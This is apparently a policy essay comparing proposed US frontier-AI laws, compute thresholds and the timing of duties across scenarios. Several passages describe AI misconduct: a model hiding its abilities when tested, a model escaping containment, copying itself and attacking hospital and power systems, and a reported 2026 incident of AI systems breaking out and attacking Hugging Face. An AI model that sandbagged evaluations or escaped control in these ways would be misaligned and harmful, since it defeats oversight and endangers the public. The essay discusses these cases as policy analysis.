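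*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that draws a sharp line through risks that usually vary continuously. Computation is an attractive basis for a threshold because, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues, officials can measure it objectively and intervene early. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but no one can test the model until it exists.

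But setting a fixed threshold also means forecasting that dangerous abilities will keep requiring that much computation. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 and very few other models above it. The negotiators assumed the threshold would identify the world's best models. California took its threshold of 10²⁶ from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. No known model exceeded that threshold when the order was issued, so it reflected an assumption that the models worth worrying about would be larger ones yet to come.

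Meanwhile, developers have learned to get the same ability from less computation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) guesses that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how much computation would be needed three years later to match a model trained exactly at each threshold.

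| Yearly improvement | Improvement over three years | Matches the EU's 10²⁵ | Matches California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10²² | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it has a model matching GPT-4 with less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent story. The sixtyfold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least computation. Such a rate may hold for a while without lasting three years. Even in the top row, though, a model could match GPT-4 with an eighth of the computation and stay well under the EU's threshold.

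Ho doesn't put much weight on his own figure, which he says might change from day to day. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and models reach the top scores on each test too quickly for it to show a long trend. A critic of one of Ho's earlier papers argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

A small experiment gives a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. But their largest training runs used a millionth of the EU threshold, and Ho describes evidence that some improvements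 help big models more. In one comparison, the design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a tiny scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computation.

Training computation also doesn't capture other ways to make a model stronger. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a developer can also let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In its example, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴.

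*The Closing Window* argues that the thresholds must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below them, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The two recommendations suit different goals. If a law is meant to address a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, its threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The EU's definition suggests a different goal, which is to cover whichever models are the most advanced. A threshold for that purpose has to rise as developers build bigger models, or it will eventually cover dozens that nobody considers advanced. Legislators can't tell whether their threshold is out of date until they have decided which goal it serves.

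In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a different measure for shared safety standards. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training and before developers teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. A limit based on loss would treat an efficient model the same as a wasteful one that predicts text equally well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published his company's figures. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code.

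Setting a loss limit would also require a forecast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the research group METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If Congress had set a limit in February 2026 at 0.15 below the level at the time, OpenAI would have reached it in almost seven years on the old trend, but in less than a year on the new one. The new trend may not last either. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had fallen behind on building bigger models and then applied two years of ordinary research at once.

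### Laws that are easier to correct

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct later. Legislators can make a law easier to correct in several ways.

An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, ends a law unless the legislature renews it. In the invented example, suppose a two-year limit cuts the cost of an unnecessary law from 10 to 4. Acting now then costs 3.2 on average, so waiting is better only if q is below 0.16. But Congress might also let a necessary law lapse. A 10 percent chance that this happens and the harm follows adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 to the average cost of acting, which raises the cut-off for q to 0.26. The expiry date is still worthwhile unless the chance of a harmful lapse is above 24 percent.

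Legislators can instead let an agency update the details. Under the EU Act, the Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Delegation is faster, but it gives a political choice to officials voters can't remove. In the United States, Congress would also have to grant the power clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

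Pilot schemes try a rule on a small scale. The EU Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office run one for the whole EU and allows more testing in real conditions. Regulators could learn from a pilot within months that a rule for hiring software is unworkable, but they would learn very little about a rule meant to prevent one catastrophe in twenty years.

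In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany wants legislators to pass several sets of rules now, with different sets applying depending on what happens, so that the law can change without another vote. If AI destroyed jobs, for instance, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise, and if it created jobs, workers would get better sick leave. He also proposes sliding scales, such as tighter limits on who may use medical research models as those models become more powerful. He thinks this would make politicians consider more possible futures and let companies know in advance what to expect.

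Skladany's approach needs triggers that courts can apply, and it covers only the events its drafters imagined. A decision tree written in Brussels in 2021 would probably have had no branch for ChatGPT. The approach also requires legislators to agree on several responses to AI, even when they can't agree on one.

An automatic rule can still beat a fixed one by a wide margin. Suppose a law's threshold starts at 10²⁶ and falls tenfold a year, following Ho's best guess, reaching 10²³ after three years. If the true rate is twofold, the threshold is about 125 times too low and covers many harmless models. If the true rate is fiftyfold, it is 125 times too high. A threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would be too high by a factor of 8 in the first case and 125,000 in the second. An agency could reduce the error further by correcting the formula each year if it had reliable figures. *Hardware-Level Governance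 of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the American rules included an independent technical way to check developers' reports.

### Whether legislatures make the corrections

Adjustable laws help only if someone adjusts them, and the record is mixed. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two until the end of 2009, then renewed those two several more times. The 2015 deadline did lead Congress to make a real change. As part of that renewal, it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier. The remaining powers lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate couldn't agree on a bill.

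Congress corrected a trial of year-round daylight saving time much faster. The United States began the trial in January 1974, during the oil crisis, and meant it to last until April 1975. Parents objected to sending children to school in the dark, and by October Congress had restored standard time for the winter. People could see the harm within days, but the harm from an unnecessary AI law would be much less visible.

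Agencies do use delegated powers, but often slowly. Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998 and left the details to the Federal Trade Commission. The agency extended its rules in 2013 to cover photos, location data and the identifiers companies use for tracking, and revised them again in 2025. A twelve-year gap would be far too long for a computing threshold. According to *Beyond Training*, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was still in force in September 2026, more than two years after the AI Act took effect.

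Rules that adjust automatically have the best record of changing. Since 1975, Social Security benefits have risen with prices under a formula that Congress passed in 1972. Congress never tied the federal minimum wage to prices, and it stayed at $7.25 for more than 15 years after 2009. But the first Social Security formula had a flaw that made new retirees' benefits rise much too fast when inflation was high, and Congress had to repair it in 1977. The flaw showed up in the programme's accounts, so legislators knew what to fix.

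These few well-known cases can't show how often legislatures revise laws in general, but they do suggest that lawmakers act when a deadline or an obvious loss forces them to. An AI law with an expiry date would therefore work better if it also required the agency to publish, six months before that date, its test results, how long its reviews delayed each model, and what developers changed as a result.

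## A worked comparison of current US proposals

As of December 2026, Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI and has passed none of them. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ in who tests the models and when, and in whether a company has to meet a federal standard.

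None of the current proposals is likely to become law this year. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Legislators therefore have time to compare the options before sponsors introduce new versions.

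### The four options

The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

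The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan explains how the July version would have worked. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. The largest developers would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private body that could inspect their records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company.

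The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on these subjects, but Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place. The revision has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan may have changed other details too, so the deadlines and time limits in the July version may differ from those in the current bill.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Private verifiers would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

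The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara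 Jacobs.

Congress could also pass nothing, which would leave the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, as the main federal policy. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. California's SB 53 would still apply, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

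The government already reviews some releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. No statute sets out what a company must show in such a review, how long officials may take, or how the company can appeal.

### Four goals that someone could check

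Following Lasswell and McDougal's advice, a lawmaker would turn each goal into events that an observer could recognise. These targets are illustrative, and someone with other values would choose differently:

- **Preventing catastrophe.** Through 2032, no frontier model contributes materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The July FRONTIER bill uses these figures to define catastrophic risk.
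- **Keeping the benefits of AI.** Government review delays a typical release by less than two months, and the public can use models nearly as good as those the companies keep in-house.
- **Limiting concentrated power.** At least four American developers remain close to the frontier, and no official can hold up a model without giving reasons to a court.
- **Preserving the ability to correct mistakes.** Developers can shut down a faulty model, and Congress can repeal a faulty rule within a year.

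These goals conflict, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, settles one of the conflicts with a formula. A developer's safety measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose a verifier expects $30 billion of benefits and a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the safety measures are adequate. They would be inadequate if the chance were 2 percent, because the expected harm would then be $40 billion.

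No forecaster can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance for an event that has never happened. Many people would also refuse to accept a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster in exchange for $30 billion of benefits, even though the formula allows it. So the bill still depends on a forecast and a choice of values, even though it sets no federal safety standards, and it would leave the forecast to a private company.

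### One preferred scenario and two dystopias

In the **preferred scenario**, every large American developer reports serious incidents to the federal government and to its home state by the end of 2027. In January 2029, outside evaluators discover that an unreleased model hides some of its abilities when it detects a test. The government orders the company to stop using the model for research, and a judge reviews and narrows the order. The company retrains the model in seven weeks, publishes what went wrong, and releases the model that spring. Five American developers are still competing at the frontier. In 2030, published test results show that one of the law's requirements has never caught a problem, and Congress repeals that requirement.

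**An AI disaster under weak rules.** In 2028 a developer uses an unreleased model for most of its AI research. The developer's own safety framework calls for a month of containment tests after each major update, but a rival is six weeks behind, and managers cut the month to four days. The auditor visits once a year and checks whether the paperwork is complete. In September the model breaks out of a test environment, copies itself to rented computers, and attacks software that hospitals and power companies use. About 400 people die before engineers find the last copy. A state office in California received a summary of the company's risk assessment in June, but nobody there had the authority to stop the model.

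**A regulator used for political ends.** In 2029 the White House tells the federal testing centre to send it all results before anyone else sees them. A company whose chief executive supported the president gets a decision on its new model in nine days. A rival that refused to hand over data about its users waits seven months, because officials keep asking for more tests and classify their reasons. The government never bans the rival's model, but the rival's customers leave, and the favoured company buys it in 2030. By 2032 two companies have the best AI, and both depend on the president's goodwill.

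Both dystopias start from events in 2026. In July, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam then sought to amend the bill to include rules on containing models.

As for the regulator, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, now called CAISSI) to report to it informally. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It therefore currently has little protection against someone who wants to alter a test result for political reasons, though none of this shows that anyone has done so.

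### How each option does

To compare the options fairly, we assume that Congress passes one of the bills in June 2027. The ratings in the table are illustrative judgements, and the reasons for them matter more.

| Option | Preferred scenario | AI disaster, September 2028 | Politicised regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | Poor. Companies admit evaluators only if they want to. | Poor. Nobody outside the company both knows about the model and can stop it. | Mixed. Officials can already favour companies informally, but a company can refuse to cooperate. |
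| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mixed. Reports and verifiers would help, but the company sets its own safety thresholds. | Mixed. A verifier might notice the shortened tests and refer the case. | Good, if the July limits remain. Orders expire, and courts review them. |
| MONITOR Act | Mixed. Testing is thorough, but it comes when the company wants to release the model. | Poor. The company never applies to release this model. | Poor. Officials can do harm just by delaying an approval. |
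| SAFE AI Act | Good. Evaluators are inside the company before it starts using the model. | Poor before December 2028, when most duties start. Good afterwards. | Poor. Officials can block models, limit their growth and see company secrets. |

The ratings come from tracing how each rule would affect the goals. To prevent the disaster in the scenario, a rule has to stop the developer from cutting its containment tests to four days. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement doesn't apply to a model that stays in-house, but officials might be able to use the Act's power to block dangerous models if they heard about this one.

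Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have a published framework and a verifier with access to its records. That makes it more likely that somebody objects, but the company pays the verifier. The July bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe. But a verifier could lose a valuable client by being stricter than its competitors. The bill doesn't explain how a young verification industry with perhaps five large customers would stay independent of them, although it would require Congress's audit office to report on the problem every year.

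Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, supports private verifiers because AI changes faster than fixed rules can. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying a "competitive market of independent verifiers" will work better. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent. Government assessors would be more independent of the companies, but in the third scenario independence from the president is what matters, and they would have less of it.

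The SAFE AI Act's rules fit the disaster scenario best. An on-site evaluator could see that the company had shortened its tests and could refuse to pass the model for internal use. But placing a team of 15 in each of five companies would take 75 evaluators, many of whom could earn far more working for the company they were watching. ABC News describes the present testing centre as tiny. If the government can fill only a third of the posts, the evaluators will probably have to choose between slow reviews and superficial ones.

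The politicised regulator scenario reverses much of this ranking. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model with a provisional order for 45 days or a final order for 90 days, and she could renew a final order only with a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. She would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and a federal court could review it. No federal official could restrict a model on such grounds in any other way. These rules would make seven months of unexplained delay much harder to impose. However, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, and that official could favour friendly ones.

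An approval law makes political abuse easier because the agency can block a company's model by never making a decision. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the company release its model if the agency doesn't respond within 60 days, but an understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through by default. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, but the Act's powers to set standards, block models and limit growth would give a dishonest official more opportunities for abuse than either rival bill would.

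This dystopia could also happen without a new law. The government has already delayed one company's release by asking, and a company that wants federal contracts may find it hard to refuse. A statute with written criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the current arrangement does, so even someone who thinks the danger from AI is small has a reason to support a narrow law.

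A lawmaker who wanted a single answer could turn the ratings into losses and compare each option's regret, or she could work out which probabilities would change her mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SAFE AI Act scores 30 points better than the FRONTIER Act in the AI disaster scenario, 45 points worse in the politicised regulator scenario, and the same in every other scenario. The SAFE AI Act is then the better choice only if the disaster is more than 1.5 times as likely as the politicised regulator. If half the risk of disaster falls before the SAFE AI Act's main duties start, and it does no better than the FRONTIER Act until then, the disaster has to be more than three times as likely.

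### What 18 months could mean

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would not have the evaluators who could identify it. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much AI could change in that time. In November METR found that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the time horizon would double 18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 times in eighteen months and reach 27 × 2⁵ = 864 hours, or about five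 months of full-time work for one person.

The July FRONTIER bill set shorter deadlines, giving the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and large developers a year to publish frameworks. The table shows the projected time horizon after delays of roughly these lengths. The middle row uses METR's early 2025 estimate of a doubling time of about seven months, based on data from the previous six years. The other rows assume faster or slower progress.

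| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 140 hours | 750 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 3.6 months | 86 hours | 270 hours | 860 hours |
| 7 months | 49 hours | 89 hours | 160 hours |

The 18-month figures differ by a factor of about 25, so a plan shouldn't treat 860 hours as a known value. The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon today is 15 hours instead of 27, five doublings give 480 hours. METR's tests cover public models, and companies may have stronger ones in-house. A model that can complete half of the five-month software projects it is given might still be unable to do original research, and the time horizon doesn't measure whether the model is dangerous.

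Even in the slowest row, the horizon grows about sixfold before the main duties start. The table also counts from November 2026, but the bill's timeline starts only when the president signs it. If that happens in June 2027, the duties begin 25 months after METR's report. At METR's rate, the horizon would then be about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work.

Congress could stagger the duties, because some need more preparation than others. A company can report a serious incident or let an evaluator see its internal test results within a month or two of a law passing, because the information already exists. A federal safety standard may well need 18 months. The regulator needs time to hire people and write tests, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. Congress could start the reporting and access duties after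 60 days and the standards when they are ready, with a final date in case they never are.

A law could also make some duties start at 18 months or when a trigger occurs, whichever is earlier, so that lawmakers wouldn't have to decide now which rate of AI progress to believe. The trigger might be a finding that a developer's best model can complete 200-hour software projects half the time. At METR's rate, that would happen in about ten months, and the duties would start then. With a seven-month doubling time, it would take about 20 months, so the duties would start at 18 months.

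The July FRONTIER bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law. Letting the regulator lower the threshold too would fix this, but a politicised regulator could then use that power to bring small companies it disliked under the law.

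### Provisions that hold up in all three scenarios

The bills do better as a source of provisions than as finished choices. Some provisions are useful, or at least do little harm, in every scenario:

- **Incident reporting that covers internal use.** It gives the preferred scenario its early warning, and in the disaster it could have alerted someone by the summer. A dishonest regulator could ignore the reports, but it couldn't easily use them to block a rival. The July FRONTIER bill would let state attorneys general receive them too, so one office couldn't bury them.
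- **Room for stronger state laws.** States can act if Washington is slow or if a president misuses the federal agency. Companies would have to follow several sets of rules, which costs something in every scenario.
- **Emergency orders that expire.** The government can stop a model quickly, and a bad order ends by itself unless officials justify a new one. The orders would be little use in the disaster scenario unless somebody reported the shortened tests.
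- **Liability for a model's unintended actions.** Courts apply it without needing the regulator's permission. It wouldn't deter the worst disasters fully, since a company can't pay more than it owns, but it fits incidents like the attack on Hugging Face well. Institute for Security and Technology holds, of a different proposal, that liability for severe harms would give the other duties consequences, and that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

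The official summary of the July bill lists no whistleblower protections, although SB 53 provides them in California. These would help in both dystopias, because an engineer could report the shortened tests and an official could report the political delays.

The more powerful provisions each depend on a particular scenario. Approval before release works if the main danger comes from releasing models and the agency is honest and well staffed. Limits on the growth of abilities are most valuable if a model in internal research is close to escaping control, but a politicised regulator could use them to hold back one company while another caught up. July's rule that only emergency orders can restrict a dangerous model protects companies from political pressure, but in a real emergency it could stop another agency from acting when the Commerce Secretary won't.

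Evaluators inside companies fall between the two groups. Much of the danger comes from giving them both access and a veto. If evaluators could see everything but had to ask a court or the Commerce Secretary to stop a model, they would still have spotted the shortened tests in time to raise an alarm. A politicised agency would have one less way to delay a rival, though it could still leak the rival's secrets.

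The comparison therefore suggests a fifth option. Congress could combine incident reporting, whistleblower protection and emergency orders that expire with evaluators who have early access but no veto, and allow limits on growth only after a trigger. This would do less harm under a politicised regulator than the SAFE AI Act and detect more internal dangers than the MONITOR Act. It would still fail if the evaluators missed the problem, or if the Commerce Secretary heard about it and did nothing.

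### What should change the choice

A lawmaker should write down in advance what would make her prefer a different option. The dates and figures here are illustrative:

- If the testing centre has a permanent leader, publishes its results again and has at least 75 evaluators by the end of 2027, approval and standards become safer choices. If its staff are still reporting informally to the White House, she should prefer narrow powers that courts review.
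- If one of the six companies has no outside auditor by January 2027, the case for relying on the Accord gets weaker. If all six publish critical audits and act on them, it gets stronger.
- If another unreleased model escapes from a test or attacks an outside company, testing before internal use should come first. A release-only law would be more attractive if the serious incidents of the next year all involved public models.
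- If similar models from different companies wait very different lengths of time for clearance, she should suspect favouritism and look for a deadline or a right of appeal.
- If METR's doubling time rises above seven months and stays there for a year, an 18-month delay is much easier to defend.
- If freely downloadable foreign models come within a month or two of the best American ones, approval before an American release will prevent less misuse.

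Some of these observations will be available before the next Congress votes. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. At that speed, the SAFE AI Act would be introduced around January 20, which would leave its sponsors time to change the start dates.

### How a defender of general law would answer

Someone who shares Gregory Dickinson's view could object that whoever writes a scenario decides the result. The SAFE AI Act gets a poor rating because the disaster is set in September 2028 and the Act's duties start that December. If the disaster were moved to January 2029, the same bill would be the best of the four. The objection is correct, so a vote should never depend on a scenario's date. The point about start dates still holds, because any disaster in the first 18 months would come before most of the Act's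 duties.

He could add that existing law already covers the real incident behind the story. Hugging Face can sue OpenAI for negligence, and the anti-hacking law covers break-ins, although its criminal penalties generally require intent, which is hard to find when a model acts on its own. On this view, Congress should wait to see whether the courts can handle such a case. If they can't, it could pass the SAFE AI Act's liability rule alone, ideally worded to cover any autonomous machine.

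Hashim would find the politicised regulator the most believable of the three scenarios, and would point out that companies try to shape the regulator before it exists. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

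These are good reasons to distrust broad powers, and they are strongest against limits on capability growth, where the regulator would need the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought no authority could have. They are less convincing as reasons to pass nothing. Hayek wanted officials to act under general rules that people could know in advance. In 2026 the government held back an AI model by private request, without such a rule. Someone who favors general rules and dislikes that has a reason to support a short statute specifying when officials may stop a model, for how long, and which court can overrule them.
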